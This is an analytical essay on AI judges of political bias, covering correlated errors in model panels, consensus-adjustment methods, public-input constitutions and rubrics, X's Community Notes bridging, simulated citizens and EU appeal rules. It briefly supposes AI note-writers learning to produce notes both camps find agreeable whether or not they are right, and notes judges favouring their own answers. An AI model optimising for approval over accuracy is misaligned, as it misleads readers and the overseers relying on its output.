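Averaging scores can increase the effect of a shared lean. In the earlier example of a reward model, one side's answers got a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations and won 55.6% of comparisons between equally good answers. If three judges all give that bonus but have independent noise, averaging their scores leaves the bonus unchanged and divides the noise's standard deviation by √3. The favoured side then wins Φ(0.2 × √3 / √2) ≈ 59.7% of the time.

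Opposite leans cancel, so if two judges on a panel of three lean equally in opposite directions, the panel leans whichever way the third does. Suppose one judge wrongly rejects 20% of good right-wing answers and 10% of good left-wing ones, another does the reverse, and a third rejects 15% of each. If their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly rejects 5.9% from both sides. But if the third judge has the same error rates as the first, the majority wrongly rejects 7.2% from the right and 4.6% from the left.

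### How often models make the same mistakes

Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The shared cause in the example above produces a correlation of 0.6, so the example is close to what these three models actually do. A standard formula converts the correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would supply as much information as *n* correlated ones:

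effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google did (0.40). On 300 pairs about safety, where preferences are less clear-cut, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok chose correctly 68% of the time, slightly less often than its average member (71%).

Adding more judges soon adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models supplied about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on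 similar tasks and also got about two effective votes.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the division of opinion among the human readers, which matters more on contested questions than matching a single right answer. The 32 models did about as well as two to four people drawn at random.

A shared misconception can make a panel less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the fifteen was right.

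A developer can improve a panel by choosing judges that differ from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with lower-ranked models that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which used sentiment and toxicity tasks, adding a second judge reduced bias more than any later addition. Bias fell further when the judges also had different prompts and rating scales.

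None of these measurements used political answers, but some evidence suggests that models also share political errors, which a majority vote would leave in place. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three older models from different developers tended to mislabel reliable right-leaning news outlets as unreliable, and unreliable centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that all the models it tested softened strong political stances towards neutral when labelling texts.

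Choosing judges from different countries may add less variety than it seems to. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had three American and three Chinese models rate images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. Human raters from each country agreed among themselves but not with the other group. On images of Chinese subjects, the American models' ratings differed from the Chinese raters' by 1.00 point on average and from the American raters' by 1.74. For the Chinese models, the gaps were 0.88 and 1.92, so the ratings from both groups of models were closer to the Chinese raters'.

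Much of this came from leniency. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so their scores were closer to those of whichever group was more generous. Shared leniency can look like a cultural preference, and perhaps like a political one if one side's standards are stricter.

### Two panels on political answers

Chalkidis's panel consisted of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The three models placed answers by GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 on a five-point scale between two opposing positions for each of six topics, including immigration and the war in Gaza. The panel's agreement beyond chance (alpha) was 0.91 for answers to prompts built from templates and 0.82 for answers to more natural, AI-written prompts. Chalkidis suggests that the natural prompts led to more hedged answers, which are harder to place.

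Agreement was lowest on Russia and Ukraine, with an alpha of 0.60 for the template prompts and 0.72 for the natural ones. Part of that drop may be statistical, because alpha tends to fall when nearly all answers are on one side, and GPT's answers to the template prompts mostly favoured Ukraine.

Of the three judges, DeepSeek disagreed most with the others, but only slightly. Its average placement of GPT's answers differed from the panel's by 0.07 points, and by at most 0.32 for any combination of topic, task and user stance. On Ukraine, it rated the answers slightly more pro-Russian. Chalkidis excluded the 2–3% or so of answers on which the judges reached no majority, so the results omit some of the hardest cases to judge.

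Chalkidis's human annotators assessed the prompts, not the answers, so their assessments can't be used to check the panel's verdicts. The sycophancy study did compare its panel with people. Its judges, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, ranked ordinary answers in nearly the same political order, with correlations of at least 0.91 between each pair. When prompts included both the user's identity and opinion, the judges agreed much less about how far the answers had shifted, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76.

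Three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory rated 100 answers from that difficult condition. The panel's mean score had a correlation of only 0.626 with the volunteers' mean, so it accounted for about 39% of the variation in their ratings. Because the test was deliberately hard, the result is little evidence of how the panel did on easier answers. Three people from one laboratory in Taiwan are also a weak standard for what counts as left or right in America. Two of the panel's three judges were among the thirteen models under test, so they sometimes graded their own answers.

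### Pulling judges towards consensus

Some methods adjust the judges' scores instead of just combining them. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models compared pairs of one another's answers. Each judge's choices produced an Elo rating for every model, a score that rises when the model's answer wins. A small neural network then changed how much each comparison counted, depending partly on how closely the two answers resembled what the judge would have written. The researchers trained this network, without human ratings, to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

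The method corrected much of the judges' self-preference. Before the adjustment, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards the range was 15% below to 4% above. On a new set of 100 prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63%, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simplified proof that moving judges towards their average never increases their total bias, but it may not reduce it either. Suppose three judges have leans of +3, −3 and 0, and the method moves each halfway to the average of 0. The leans become +1.5, −1.5 and 0, and the total, ignoring signs, falls from 6 to 3. If the leans are instead +3, +3 and 0, the average is +2 and they become +2.5, +2.5 and +1. The total is still 6, and the one fair judge now leans too.

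The paper acknowledges that UDA might reinforce a bias that most judges share. In one experiment, when the researchers removed the information about each judge's own writing, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below where it had started. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus".

LLM-FACETS includes a statistical check for "rogue judges". This carries a similar risk, because on a panel with a shared lean, the flagged judge may be the only fair one. LLM-FACETS also describes CARE, a method that models correlations between judges to separate shared preferences, such as a liking for long answers, from real quality. A political lean is harder to separate because the sides disagree about which features of an answer count as quality.

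Hossain and colleagues give less weight to agreement between judges that are known to make the same mistakes. To find those judges, they need a small set of examples with trusted verdicts. For political answers, the deliberately damaged essays suggested earlier could serve as that set. But even with access to the correct answers, the established methods of combining votes that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

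### Who picks the panel

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of imaginary juries that decide whether online posts are harmfully misleading. Participants had to imagine that they disagreed with the decision, so the ratings roughly measure whether people accept decisions that go against them. On a seven-point scale, a panel of subject experts scored about 4.2, a computer algorithm about 3.0 and a coin flip about 2.8. Participants rated juries of ordinary people as more legitimate when the juries were politically balanced, larger, better informed or able to discuss the case. The highest-rated of these juries scored about as well as the experts.

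These results come from human juries and may not carry over to AI. A balanced human jury includes conservatives and progressives, who have to live with the rules they apply. A model whose answers lean right doesn't represent conservatives in that sense, and conservatives didn't choose it. A panel's size could also mislead the public. Thirty jurors bring more separate judgments than three, but 32 models may supply only two effective votes. A company could therefore win acceptance by adding models that barely change the verdicts, which is the sort of ceremony Abiri warns about.

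If its members' leans offset one another, a politically diverse panel has a better claim to decide than a single model does. Developers would have to show that the leans offset from how the judges grade matched answers, because those with different politics can still grade alike, as Khetan and Khetan's judges did.

In all these studies the researchers chose the judges. If a company chooses them, it can try several panels and report the one that rates its product most favorably. The company could make such selective reporting harder by naming the panel before the test and publishing each judge's verdicts separately. Lee and colleagues make a related recommendation, that researchers report how well a judge matches each group of people instead of one pooled figure.

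In commercial arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Groups on opposite sides of the abortion debate could similarly each nominate an AI judge and agree on a third, so the developer would no longer choose the deciding judge. This is harder to arrange in a country with six political parties, or on a question that doesn't divide people into two camps.

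## Can the public write the rules or ratify the verdicts?

Members of the public who don't choose the judges of AI systems could still help write the rules those judges apply, or vote on whether particular verdicts should stand. People can agree on a rule and still disagree about the verdicts. Most supporters and opponents of abortion rights would probably accept a rule that answers should be unbiased, then disagree about whether an answer that leaves the limit on abortion to legislatures is unbiased. AI companies have experimented mainly with public input into rules. Social media companies have a longer record of seeking public approval for individual verdicts, which X uses to decide which corrections appear under posts.

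### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write principles for a constitutional critic. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

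The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

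Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one agree with a statement. It would win about two thirds of a pooled vote but score only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in both groups. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and acknowledge that other thresholds were possible. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to a judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

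The researchers trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described behavior to aim for than behavior to avoid. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and Anthropic's slightly more harmless.

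The public constitution didn't move the model towards either political side. The model's answers to opinion surveys matched those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, two to three percentage points less closely than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. But it was more likely to answer contested questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

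The participants asked for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible", but they never saw a model's answers or said what an unbiased answer to a political question would look like. The training process determined what counted as unbiased. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and had no direct measure of how closely it followed the constitution.

A later experiment started from disputed questions instead of general principles. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it responds to three divisive prompts, one of which asked for advice about abortion. Participants then voted on which of the resulting values were wiser. Afterwards, 89% called the outcome fair, even if their own value had not come first. This is unusually direct evidence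 that people who lose can accept the outcome, though they had all taken part and no company was about to apply the result to them. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose generating constitutions from people's reasons and values as well as their preferences.

### OpenAI's comparison of people with its rules

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers instead of writing principles. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on matters where people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

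OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% therefore measures agreement between people and one AI judge's reading of the rules, and a different judge might have read them differently. OpenAI notes, for example, that several rankings could fit the Model Spec's line that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. It also notes that the judge's earlier training used human preference data. That training could have raised the agreement even where the rules gave little guidance.

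A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI news site, the company adopted a clarification that allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. It also postponed a change to allow erotica for consenting adults.

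In its defence, OpenAI says participants judged answers one at a time and had no reason to think about mass persuasion. The argument has some force, since a tailored message may look harmless on its own and still be dangerous in millions of versions. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they never had a chance to respond to this argument. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still lists collective alignment among the ways the public can influence the rules.

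### Rubrics that the public wrote

That project's successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), produced something much closer to a grader's instructions, using criteria that the 2025 participants had written and rated for individual prompts. Each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add others. After cleaning, the data held about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible ones per prompt.

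The core rubric for a question about universal basic income calls for evidence from real trials, thorough arguments for and against, and a discussion of work incentives. People on both sides could probably accept that. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Its core rubric calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also for a statement that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A grader with this rubric would deduct a point from an answer that helped a traditional religious parent explain their beliefs without endorsing or disputing them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubrics often reflect the dominant views among participants. If most of them had held traditional views, the rubric might have penalised an answer that affirmed the equal legitimacy of same-sex relationships.

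To test the rubrics, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The rate was about the same for newcomers and for the 685 people who had taken part in the original study, so even people who had helped to write the rules preferred the lower-scoring answer nearly 40% of the time. Many of the choices were close because the answers were rewrites of one another. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking more often, on about three quarters of pairs.

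Hitzig and colleagues offer the rubrics as a way to diagnose a model's behaviour, not as rules for it. They point out that anyone who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. This gives rubrics an advantage over a reward model, whose preferences nobody can edit one at a time.

### How bridging works on X

X uses Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. Contributors write short notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree have found it helpful. The system applies bridging to verdicts, because raters decide whether a particular note should appear.

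The basic algorithm predicts each rating from four terms:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is the average level of all ratings. The rater intercept measures generosity, so it is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. It plays much the same role as strictness does for an AI judge. The rater factor places a person on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor shows which end of that scale a note appeals to. The software infers the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without anyone labeling the raters as left or right. In the United States, the scale still largely follows party politics.

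The last term is large when raters like a note because it suits their side. The note intercept measures how much better a note is rated than its political appeal would predict, and X generally shows a note when its intercept reaches about 0.40.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Of these raters, 80 are from camp A and have a factor of −1, and 20 are from camp B and have a factor of +1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The global mean is 0.30, and every rater intercept is zero.

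| | Camp A finds it helpful | Camp B finds it helpful | All raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95% | 15% | 79% | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For Note 1, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.25 + (−1 × −0.40) = 0.95 for camp A and 0.30 + 0.25 + (1 × −0.40) = 0.15 for camp B, which matches the ratings. More people liked Note 1, but only Note 2 passes the threshold. In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the global mean, so camp A gets no extra weight for being four times as large. The real system also penalises large intercepts, which keeps a note from passing on a handful of ratings.

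Bridging formulas differ in how much division they allow. If everyone in camp A and half of camp B liked a note, its intercept would be 0.45 and it would pass. Under the formula for the public constitution, the same support would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, well short of 0.723. Maximum equal approval would favor an alternative that narrowed the gap between the camps.

The public could ratify an AI judge's verdicts by the same method. Readers would see the abortion answer and the grader's verdict that it is fair, then rate whether they accept the verdict. People can't do this for every score in training, but they could do it for a sample. If each verdict needed 50 ratings, the 38,252 votes in the Polis exercise would have covered about 765 verdicts.

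### When AI writes the notes

X began a pilot in July 2025 that lets AI systems write notes. People's ratings still decide which notes appear, and AI-written notes have to meet the same bridging standard as any others. This arrangement resembles public ratification of an AI judge's work more closely than any of the experiments with rules do.

The main weakness of Community Notes, already clear when the pilot started, is that most notes are never published and the rest appear late. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined about 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Those that did took about two weeks on average to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Even after two weeks, most people who were going to see a post had probably seen it.

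These figures describe notes from before the pilot. AI can make notes faster to write, but each note still has to wait for ratings. If AI doubled the number of notes and the raters did no more work, each note would get half as many ratings, and a smaller share of notes might reach the threshold. An operator that asked the public to ratify an AI judge's verdicts would face the same shortage of raters. AI writers might also learn to produce notes that raters from both camps find agreeable, whether or not the notes are right.

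### Can models stand in for citizens?

Simulated people would remove the shortage of raters. A developer could give a model a profile, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman who distrusts the media, and ask it how she would rate a verdict. Thousands of these ratings would cost little.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) compared simulated readers with real ones. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, to make them less biased. In the first study it only replaced emotive words, so that Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it. The 176 conservative participants' ratings of anti-conservative bias fell by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 6, which was not a significant change. The researchers then had o3-mini answer as each participant, using that person's profile, and the simulated ratings fell by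 0.44. Five other models, including GPT-5, also predicted an effect that the participants had not shown.

In the second study, o3-mini rephrased the headlines more thoroughly, for instance by saying that critics viewed the policy as permitting discrimination. This did work on people, lowering conservatives' ratings of bias by 0.34 points and increasing their trust in the headlines. Simulated conservatives' ratings of bias fell by 0.96 points, nearly three times as much. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the new versions, but the 172 liberals in the study did not.

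The simulations were also wrong about who would respond. All six models predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political side. Strength of identification made no difference among the human participants, but those with less trust in the media responded more. A developer who relied on the simulated readers would overestimate the benefit of an edit and might aim it at the wrong people. Feroz and Kunst tested only headlines from a liberal outlet, so the study does not show whether models make the same mistakes about liberals reading conservative news.

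*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026) reports a larger simulation, in which 20 language models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases and made 432,000 decisions. The jurors judged crimes rather than AI output. GPT-5.4 wrote the twelve juror profiles, which ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Simulated conservatives were the harshest, followed by moderates and then liberals. The jurors also tended to respond better to a defendant's statement when the defendant's background suited their politics.

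Wu cites research in which real conservative jurors were more likely to convict, so the pattern may be realistic. It may also be a stereotype that the instructions encouraged, since each profile included the juror's political leaning and the model was told that its background might affect its decision. The human comparison could not show which explanation is right, because it involved only twelve people, nearly all of whom placed themselves near the political centre.

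On the 25 cases that people also judged, hearing the defendant's statement made the human verdicts slightly harsher on average. Sixteen of the 20 models also became harsher, but the other four became more lenient. An operator who wanted a particular result could choose the model accordingly.

Simulated citizens may still be useful for finding confusing questions or obvious objections before a survey begins. They are much less useful for ratification, which depends on the consent of actual people, because even a perfect prediction that conservatives would accept a verdict is no substitute for asking them.

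### Samples and organised groups

How the researchers chose these samples matters more than their size. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but Anthropic's participants were all Americans, and OpenAI's all read English and chose to take part. Adding 10,000 more people of the same kind would fix neither problem. The companies can correctly reply that even an imperfect sample is broader than the few employees who would otherwise write the rules, but this supports using the results as advice more than treating them as the public's decision.

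Samples can also become small once researchers divide them up. An average of only about 17 people contributed to each rubric in CoVal. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points. The full version of CoVal multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One person who writes a criterion and rates it +10 therefore has as much influence on the score as sixteen people who give another criterion an average of +5.

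An organised group could also take over a system that is open to everyone. Bridging offers some protection. In the example of the two notes, another 500 supporters from camp A would not raise Note 1's intercept if they voted like the rest of their camp. But activists could rate like members of camp B for months and then all support Note 1. If eight of camp B's 20 raters did this, the camp's approval would rise from 15% to about 49%, and the note would pass with an intercept of 0.42. Infiltrating the smaller camp takes fewer activists. Using a survey company to recruit a sample that matches the population, as the researchers did for the Polis exercise, should make this harder because activists cannot count on being selected.

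### Minorities and deadlock

The law article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose would govern everyone. The product formula partly addresses this problem, since neither of the two groups can outvote the other. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If 10% of each group belong to a religious minority that unanimously opposes a statement, and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enters the constitution.

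Researchers could define more groups, but each additional group makes agreement harder to reach. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 when there are two groups and only 0.52 when there are four. Protecting more minorities therefore means adopting fewer rules, and the first ones lost will usually be those on the most divided questions, where a judge most needs guidance. Legal rights can protect some minority interests without a vote, although countries disagree about those rights too.

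People may deadlock less often over answers than over policies. Those who will never agree on whether abortion should be legal may still agree that an answer describes both positions fairly. For each of the 20 issues they studied, including abortion, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer that had solid approval from both sides. Someone still has to decide what happens when people can't agree. On X, a note that doesn't win enough support stays hidden, which favours the author of the post. If the public can't agree on whether a classifier was right to block an answer, the operator must either release it or keep it blocked, and each choice favours one side.

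### Who has the last word

So far, companies have kept control of what public input can change. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability from the Polis exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but a small group wrote the much longer document that replaced it. OpenAI states that public input is less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy. The political change that LLMBase reports was a clarification, while the more substantial request for tailored content failed.

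A company has reasons to keep a veto. It is responsible for harm its products cause, and a thousand people who each spend a short time on a survey cannot examine every risk. Voters could also demand something illegal, or something that people in other countries would reject. But if a company accepts only suggestions that fit its existing principles, consultation improves the wording of the rules and leaves authority with the company. Abiri's warning about legitimacy-washing applies here, because a survey can make rules look democratic even if the public could not have changed anything important.

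A company could limit its own discretion without giving up the veto. Before the consultation, it could publish the level of cross-party support a proposal needs and commit to adopting any proposal that reaches that level, unless it gives a specific public reason for refusing. Participants could then vote on whether they accept that reason. In OpenAI's case, the people who wanted tailored political content would have heard the argument about mass targeting, and some might have changed their minds.

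## How should a disputed verdict be appealed?

A company can keep final authority over its rules and still let people challenge how its AI judge applies them. Suppose a classifier blocks the abortion answer for taking a political side. The user might argue that the verdict is wrong, because saying that legislatures should set the limit doesn't take a side. They might accept that the verdict follows the rule but object to the rule itself, because they want a chatbot that gives opinions. They might also object to the choice of judge, perhaps because the same company made the classifier and the chatbot. A reviewer can handle a complaint about one verdict by rereading the answer. Changing the rule or the judge would affect every later verdict, so only someone with authority over the whole system can approve it.

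### Who can complain

Users have the clearest standing to bring a complaint, because they see the refusal and want the answer. A developer has a similar interest when another company's judge grades its model. Meta, for example, could dispute the 66% even-handedness score that Anthropic's grader gave Llama 4, and it has the staff to do so. People described in an answer are in a weaker position. If a chatbot writes that opponents of abortion only want to control women, and the grader rates the answer as fair, the user who asked may be content and the opponents will probably never see it.

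When a reward model gives verdicts in training, no identifiable party loses, so the company would have nobody to notify. It could instead let organisations such as churches, parties and campaign groups challenge the reward model's record on a published sample of verdicts. The company would then have to decide which organisations qualify, and that is a political choice.

### The European model

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the most developed legal model for appeals against automated decisions about speech. Its redress rules cover what users post online. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account because of it, must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule and why the post breaks it, any use of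 automation, and the ways to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed contents. Online platforms also send their statements to an EU database, though studies have found large differences in what they submit.

Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the opponents of abortion in the example could report the answer and appeal if the company stood by it.

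Platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, points out that this wording may let staff supervise the complaints system without examining every complaint. On that reading, an AI judge could hear most appeals against another AI judge's verdicts.

Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, which must be independent of both platforms and complainants. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and platforms pay most of the cost. Platforms must engage in good faith, but the body's decisions do not bind them.

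### How often users win

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through online platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

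| Decision by Appeals Centre Europe | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of all these cases but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. The 59% figure is better evidence of the quality of the platforms' decisions, although it doesn't measure their overall error rate, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. The default decisions mainly reflect platforms' failure to cooperate, especially over suspended accounts.

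Winning an appeal often doesn't change the platform's decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that found against the platform in 84.4% of concluded cases. The outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only around 13% at Meta's platforms, where fewer than 7% of complainants got what they had asked for. Eder, Russo and colleagues all work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for such bodies. The fee system also deserves some suspicion. Users choose the body and platforms pay, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business, even though the DSA forbids linking its members' pay to outcomes.

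Meta's Oversight Board selects a small number of cases. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's recommendations on wider policy are only advisory. Meta created and funded the board. The trust that administers it also gave the grant that established Appeals Centre Europe, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

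The board can also overturn a decision that follows Facebook's rule, as it did with the comment about a "cowardly bot". Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. The board therefore offers a stronger remedy than the European bodies and more room to question a rule, but it will hear very few users' appeals, while the European bodies are open to many more people.

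### Where the rules stop

Legislators wrote the act's redress rules for users' posts, and they do not cover most verdicts by AI judges. The duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply when a company restricts "information provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. A chatbot's answer comes from the company, so if a classifier blocks the abortion answer, these rules do not entitle the user to a statement of reasons, an internal complaint or an outside review.

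If the user posts the answer on Facebook and Facebook removes it, all three rights apply to the post. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined 40 social media platforms and found that most apply their existing content rules to AI-generated posts. The platforms that describe safeguards for their own AI tools treat those safeguards separately from their content rules. A chatbot company that suspended an account because of what the user typed would come closer to being covered by the act, but its duties would depend on how the law classified the service. These redress rules do not cover scores from graders and reward models.

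The EU's AI Act fills little of this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category meant for uses such as hiring and credit. Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, an unofficial copy of part of the act, shows that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may also complain to a national authority. The authority takes such complaints into account in its monitoring but doesn't hear appeals against individual verdicts.

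### What evidence should overturn a verdict

An explanation may tell a user why a decision went against them without helping them overturn it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish evidence that a model makes mistakes from evidence that it made one in a particular case. In one of their examples, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repayment from recorded facts and lends if the estimate is above a threshold. A decision is "normatively correct" if the bank lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. It is "epistemically correct" if it matches the decision that the true probability, given accurate facts, would support.

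The abortion answer fits this scheme only if the developer's rule has a result that someone can check. Suppose an answer counts as fair when at least half the readers on each side would call it fair, and the grader predicts that this one will fall short. The four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest, then look like this:

| Level | What the critic shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The verdict is wrong about the thing it was meant to predict | In a survey, 62% of one side and 58% of the other call the answer fair |
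| Epistemic contestability | The judge's information, correctly recorded and weighed, does not support the verdict | The grader received the answer without its last paragraph, and passes the full version |
| Somewhere contestability | The judge gives a wrong verdict on some very similar case | Changing "fetus" to "unborn child" reverses the verdict, although the wording should make no difference |
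| Somewhere inaccuracy | The judge's estimate is off for some very similar case | Adding a reliable source lowers the predicted approval |

Only the top two levels justify reversing a verdict. Changing "fetus" to "unborn child" changed the verdict, so the grader is wrong about at least one version, but its mistake may be passing the reworded answer rather than failing the original. Common methods of explaining a model's decisions reach only the bottom two levels, even when people have correct intuitions about how the model should behave.

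Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can reach the higher levels. A user can show that the judge worked from wrong information, such as the shortened answer, or can supply relevant evidence it lacked, such as the survey. The user can also show that equally good models disagree about the case. Suppose a developer could have chosen any of ten graders, all trained the same way apart from arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. Seven fail the abortion answer and three pass it. If "fail" is the right verdict, three are wrong, and if "pass" is right, seven are. The chance that a grader picked at random gets this case wrong is therefore at least

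min(0.7, 0.3) = 30%

A developer could decide in advance to send a case to a person if the figure is above, say, 20%. But if all ten graders agree, the formula gives a minimum of zero, even if they all made the same mistake.

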